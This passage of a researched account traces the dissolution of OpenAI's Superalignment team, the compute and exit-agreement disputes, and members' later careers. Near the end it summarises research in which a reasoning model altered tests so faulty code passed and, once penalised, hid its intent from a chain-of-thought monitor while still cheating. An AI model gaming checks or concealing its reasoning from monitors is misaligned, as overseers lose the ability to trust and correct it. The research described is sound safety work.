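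Leike wrote "I resigned" within hours of Sutskever's announcement. In a post of 17 May, reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he said that the previous day had been his last. He then published his reasons, collected in the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment, and he doubted that it was on course to solve those problems.

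A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike. That fits Leike's account of a long disagreement. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended his account by asking OpenAI's employees to act with the seriousness their work called for and telling them he was counting on them to change the culture.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint reply and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team to do that theoretical work.

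### The dispute over compute

Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Four days later Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of compute. His sources were about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work.

They said OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and that between budget meetings researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra capacity for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, they said. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. One source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

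Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

Two former members, Leike and Aschenbrenner, have supported the main claim under their own names. Leike did so in his posts, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI decided not to keep the commitment. Aschenbrenner said reasonable people could argue about the right amount of compute, but he complained that OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit researchers, and had made it precisely because some product would always seem more urgent than long-term research.

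OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The evidence that the team received much less than 20% is strong. But the pledge covered four years and research on the problem in general, so a ten-month shortfall for one team did not strictly break it. OpenAI's defense would be more convincing if the company had published a schedule, or figures for what it spent. Kahn's sources could not have known in May 2024 whether OpenAI would later make up the difference through other teams.

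### The end of the team

OpenAI confirmed on 17 May that the team would no longer exist as a separate group. It told the remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's count, that it was reassigning them within the company. These transfers affected more people than the resignations and dismissals combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had resigned in April, later told Goldman that some of those who stayed could continue similar work on other teams.

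John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment, and Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts". Google and Meta had made similar changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and argued that safety work should happen throughout a company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at securing resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's history gives some support to both views. Although it was a dedicated team, it could not get the compute it asked for, but its members also thought they had less influence after losing their most senior advocate.

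Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (Morris, 2024). The committee was an oversight body and did not replace the team's research.

### The exit agreements

Few departing employees had criticized OpenAI in public, and in May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed one likely reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was worth a great deal of money.

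Kokotajlo gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement, according to Fortune (2024). Aschenbrenner also refused to sign it, and told Patel that his equity was worth close to a million dollars. His position differed from Kokotajlo's because OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares were due to vest.

On 18 May, Altman wrote in response that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if a person declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for canceling equity, said he had not known about it, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed". He said the company was already rewriting the paperwork and that former employees who had signed the old version could contact him to have it fixed. Within about a week, OpenAI wrote to former employees and released them from the ban on criticizing it.

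OpenAI had never enforced the provision, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Silence before OpenAI lifted the ban is therefore poor evidence that someone was content when they left. Saunders's "No comment" and his willingness to talk a few months later both fit this explanation, although he did not say either time that an agreement was the reason. Leike published his criticism the day before Altman's post, so either he had not signed or he had decided to take the risk. Silence after the end of May is better evidence, but many people never explain publicly why they changed jobs.

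### Departures by August 2024

Three more documented members, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, had left by late August. Goldman lists all three, along with Schulman and four people whose membership of the team is not established. She presents all eight as departures, mentions no dismissals among them, and quotes none of them on their reasons.

In her article, Kokotajlo attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, and denied that they had coordinated. He suspected that many of them shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and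 welcomed "rigorous debate" about risk.

Kokotajlo said that he could not speak for everyone, and he had left before the people on the list did. His impression deserves some weight because he still had friends working on safety at OpenAI, but it cannot establish why Burns or Wu resigned. They may have left because OpenAI had broken up their team and their manager had gone, which would lead many researchers to look for other work whatever they thought about AGI.

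Fortune (2024) reported on 6 August that Schulman was leaving, less than three months after he took over OpenAI's alignment research. It was the second time that year that the research had lost its leader.

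## Where members went, and who stayed at OpenAI

At least three members of the team went to Anthropic, a rival AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and a fourth probably did. At least three more were still publishing research from OpenAI in late 2025. The table covers everyone who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, plus William Saunders. Each date is when the evidence is from, so some people may have moved since.

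| Person | First known post after the team | Latest confirmed post | Evidence for the latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder of Safe Superintelligence Inc., June 2024 | Its chief executive, July 2026 | Company announcement |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic, May 2024 | Co-lead of Alignment Science at Anthropic, by December 2025 | Profile by a training program |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic, December 2024 | Chosen to head a US government AI center, April 2026, and removed within days | Press reports |
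| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research at OpenAI | Assistant professor at New York University and researcher at Anthropic, spring 2026 | His own website |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Probably Anthropic | Alignment researcher, 2026; employer not established | Research paper |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founder of the Situational Awareness fund, 2024 | Still running it, November 2026 | Press reports |
| William Saunders | Not established | METR, undated | Employer's profile |
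| Jeffrey Wu | Not established | Not established | None |
| Bowen Baker | OpenAI | OpenAI, November 2025 | Research paper |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | OpenAI, November 2025 | Research paper |
| Manas Joglekar | OpenAI | OpenAI, December 2025 | Research paper |
| Yining Chen | Not established | Not established | None |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Not established | Not established | None |

### Anthropic

Leike announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024, twelve days after his last day at OpenAI. He wrote that he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. All three were part of the Superalignment plan, so he was taking much of the team's program to a competitor.

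His current title is less clear. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team in an undated profile that was online by December 2025 (MATS's *Jan Leike*). But in September 2026, Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. The two men may share the job, or Hubinger may have taken it over after the profile was written.

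Stanciuc's article was about Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Sutskever and Leike had admitted much the same about OpenAI in their 2023 announcement.

MeriTalk reported that Burns's LinkedIn profile lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024. He had left OpenAI by late August, and what he did in between is not established. At Anthropic, he and Leike co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), whose first author was Jiaxin Wen. The paper returns to Burns's earlier question of how to find out what a model knows without giving it correct answers. The researchers had a pretrained model search for labels that were consistent with one another, each of which it could predict from the others, and then trained it on those labels.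 On some standard tests, this worked as well as training on correct answers. It failed on concepts that were not already natural to the model, such as one person's arbitrary taste in poems, so developers could not use it to teach a model a value it had never learned.

Kirchner's move is less well documented. He wrote a 2026 paper on automated alignment research with Wen, which suggests that he was working with the same group at Anthropic, although researchers often write papers with people at other institutions.

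An older version of Izmailov's website, from before he left OpenAI, describes him as a research scientist there, "working on reasoning in AI", who had also worked on aligning superintelligence. This supports the report that he had changed teams before OpenAI dismissed him. He also wrote there that he would join New York University (NYU) in the fall of 2025, so he had arranged that post while still at OpenAI.

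After leaving, he briefly listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as his next employer, then replaced it with Anthropic. It is unclear from the listing alone whether he ever started work at xAI. According to his CV, he worked on scalable oversight at Anthropic. By 2025 he had also contributed to the company's Claude 3.7 model, according to *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), a biography for a conference workshop.

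NYU's Tandon School of Engineering confirms Izmailov's appointment as an assistant professor and his time on the Superalignment team. In the school's announcement, he predicted that "achieving AGI is going to be harder than many people think". On his current website, he lists a machine learning course for spring 2026 and says he is also a researcher at Anthropic, so he seems to have added the university post to his industry job.

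John Schulman, who took charge of OpenAI's alignment research when the team closed, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. He doesn't count toward the team's total because nothing shows he was a member.

Wu had left OpenAI by late August 2024, but what he did next is not established. His name and Yining Chen's are both so common that a matching name on a later paper would not be enough to identify either of them.

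### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), on 19 June 2024, five weeks after he resigned. His cofounders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Their stated aim was to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. On its website, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it would pursue that goal without selling other products first, and says this approach insulates it from short-term commercial pressure.

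At OpenAI, Sutskever's team had competed with products for compute. SSI has no products, but it depends on investors who expect a return eventually. It had raised $1 billion by September 2024. In March 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue, investors valued it at $30 billion. Unlike the Superalignment team, SSI is also trying to build a superintelligence.

Meta tried to buy the company in the first half of 2025, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta that July, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. In November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he might depart from the straight-shot plan, because superintelligence could take a long time to reach and it was valuable for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. He also said he wanted to build an AI that cares about sentient life, which recalls his earlier habit of asking whether a model loves humanity.

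On 27 July 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion. By late 2026, Sutskever therefore had far more money and compute than the Superalignment team ever had, though SSI has said little publicly about how it would make a superintelligence safe.

### Burns and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to head its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. The department had set up the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Burns lost the post within days, and accounts differ on whether he had started the job.

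The first report appeared on Thursday 23 April. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to a note on the article, an earlier version had said Burns "would leave CAISI", so the outlet had revised its account of his status.

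The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported instead that Burns started work on the Monday and that the White House forced him out on the Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected. One source said Burns had been asked to resign that afternoon.

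Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns "was bumped because of his association with Anthropic". Ball said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

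The two accounts may describe the same week, since a new official can start work on Monday and still be filling in forms on Thursday. The Post's version has more detail and explains the sudden change, whereas the department gave no reason except that it wanted to go in a different direction. Later articles mostly treat Burns as a former director. For instance, Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* calls him one and says the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk credits the Post for its account, so it adds no independent support.

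Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned within about three months of Burns's removal, and Arvind Raman was to take over as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Raman heads the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. It is not established what Burns did next or whether he returned to Anthropic.

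### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. His main forecast was that by 2027 AI systems would be able to do AI research themselves. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of them at once and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year, which would lead to superintelligence. He also argued that the United States had to protect this technology from China and other rivals.

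The forecast resembles the team's plan for an automated alignment researcher, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario AI systems speed up all AI research, which would leave much less time for checking. Its date roughly matches the one in the document he had shared outside OpenAI.

He then started an investment fund named after the essay and bet on companies that supply AI developers with data centers, chips and power. The fund reached about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, although some reports give only "more than $20 billion". *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed enough to invest about four dollars for each dollar of its own. When AI infrastructure stocks fell in July, its lenders demanded money and it had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares, mostly to the investment firm Citadel.

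Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that by 19 November the fund was managing more than $10 billion, mainly in private companies, and that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with new borrowing. Its holdings included an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. The losses are weak evidence of whether his forecast was right, since a temporary fall in prices can cause a fund with that much debt to fail. But his investments give him a financial interest in the AI boom, which is relevant when he predicts that it will continue.

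### Saunders's public advocacy

On 4 June 2024, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo were among 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies about what such employees may tell the public. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did, and six signed anonymously.

The letter came out less than three weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Its signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to promise not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks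 after other routes had failed. This was the most contentious request because an employee could misjudge whether a secret was dangerous. The signers tried to limit this problem by accepting that companies could still protect trade secrets.

Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, alongside former OpenAI director Helen Toner. He said AGI might arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

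Saunders's statement about security supports part of Aschenbrenner's complaint, which OpenAI had played down. But Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about foreign governments, while Saunders was talking about what the company's own staff could have taken. Neither claim shows that anyone stole a model.

Saunders later joined METR, an AI evaluation group, where he can study the risks of advanced AI from outside the companies that build it. METR's profile of him does not include a start date.

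### Those who stayed at OpenAI

Papers from 2025 show that at least some of the researchers whom OpenAI reassigned continued with closely related work.

Baker was first author of *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Baker and his colleagues trained one on programming tasks and had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its reasoning for signs of cheating, such as changing a test so that bad code would pass. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalized the model for writing down its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it stopped revealing the intention but kept cheating. Leike had warned in 2023 that developers should keep some checks out of training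 for this reason.

Gao led *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which Baker co-wrote. The sparse autoencoder that Gao had worked on for the Superalignment team was a tool for interpreting a finished model. For the new paper, the researchers trained small language models to be easier to understand by forcing most of their connections to zero during training. They could then find the few parts that carried out a simple task, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. These models take a lot of compute to train relative to their abilities, so the method is still far from explaining a model as large as GPT-4.

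Joglekar was first author of *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), in which researchers trained a model to answer and then write a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting that it cheated didn't lower the model's reward for the answer. The report can still miss mistakes that the model didn't detect.

Tom Dupré la Tour, one of the lead researchers on the autoencoder paper, was also still at OpenAI in 2025. He co-wrote *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), about models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. He and his colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features of the model's activity responsible for the misbehavior.

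These papers are good evidence that research on oversight and interpretability continued after the team ended. They don't show how much compute OpenAI gave that research, and they cover only four of the team's former members. The later jobs of most others who led the team's papers are not established.

OpenAI reorganized its safety work several more times. In September 2024 it made Joshua Achiam head of a small new Mission Alignment team, meant to promote the company's mission inside and outside OpenAI. The team, which OpenAI closed in February 2026, did not take over Superalignment's technical research. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well OpenAI and the wider world were preparing for AGI.

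The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety and a co-author of the confessions paper. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the team's interim head, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

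Stan counts the 2026 merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI placed its safety organization under a research leader. That count appears to exclude the closure of the Superalignment team, which happened 26 months before the merger. The merger went further than the closure because it also included Safety Systems, the group responsible for models already in use.
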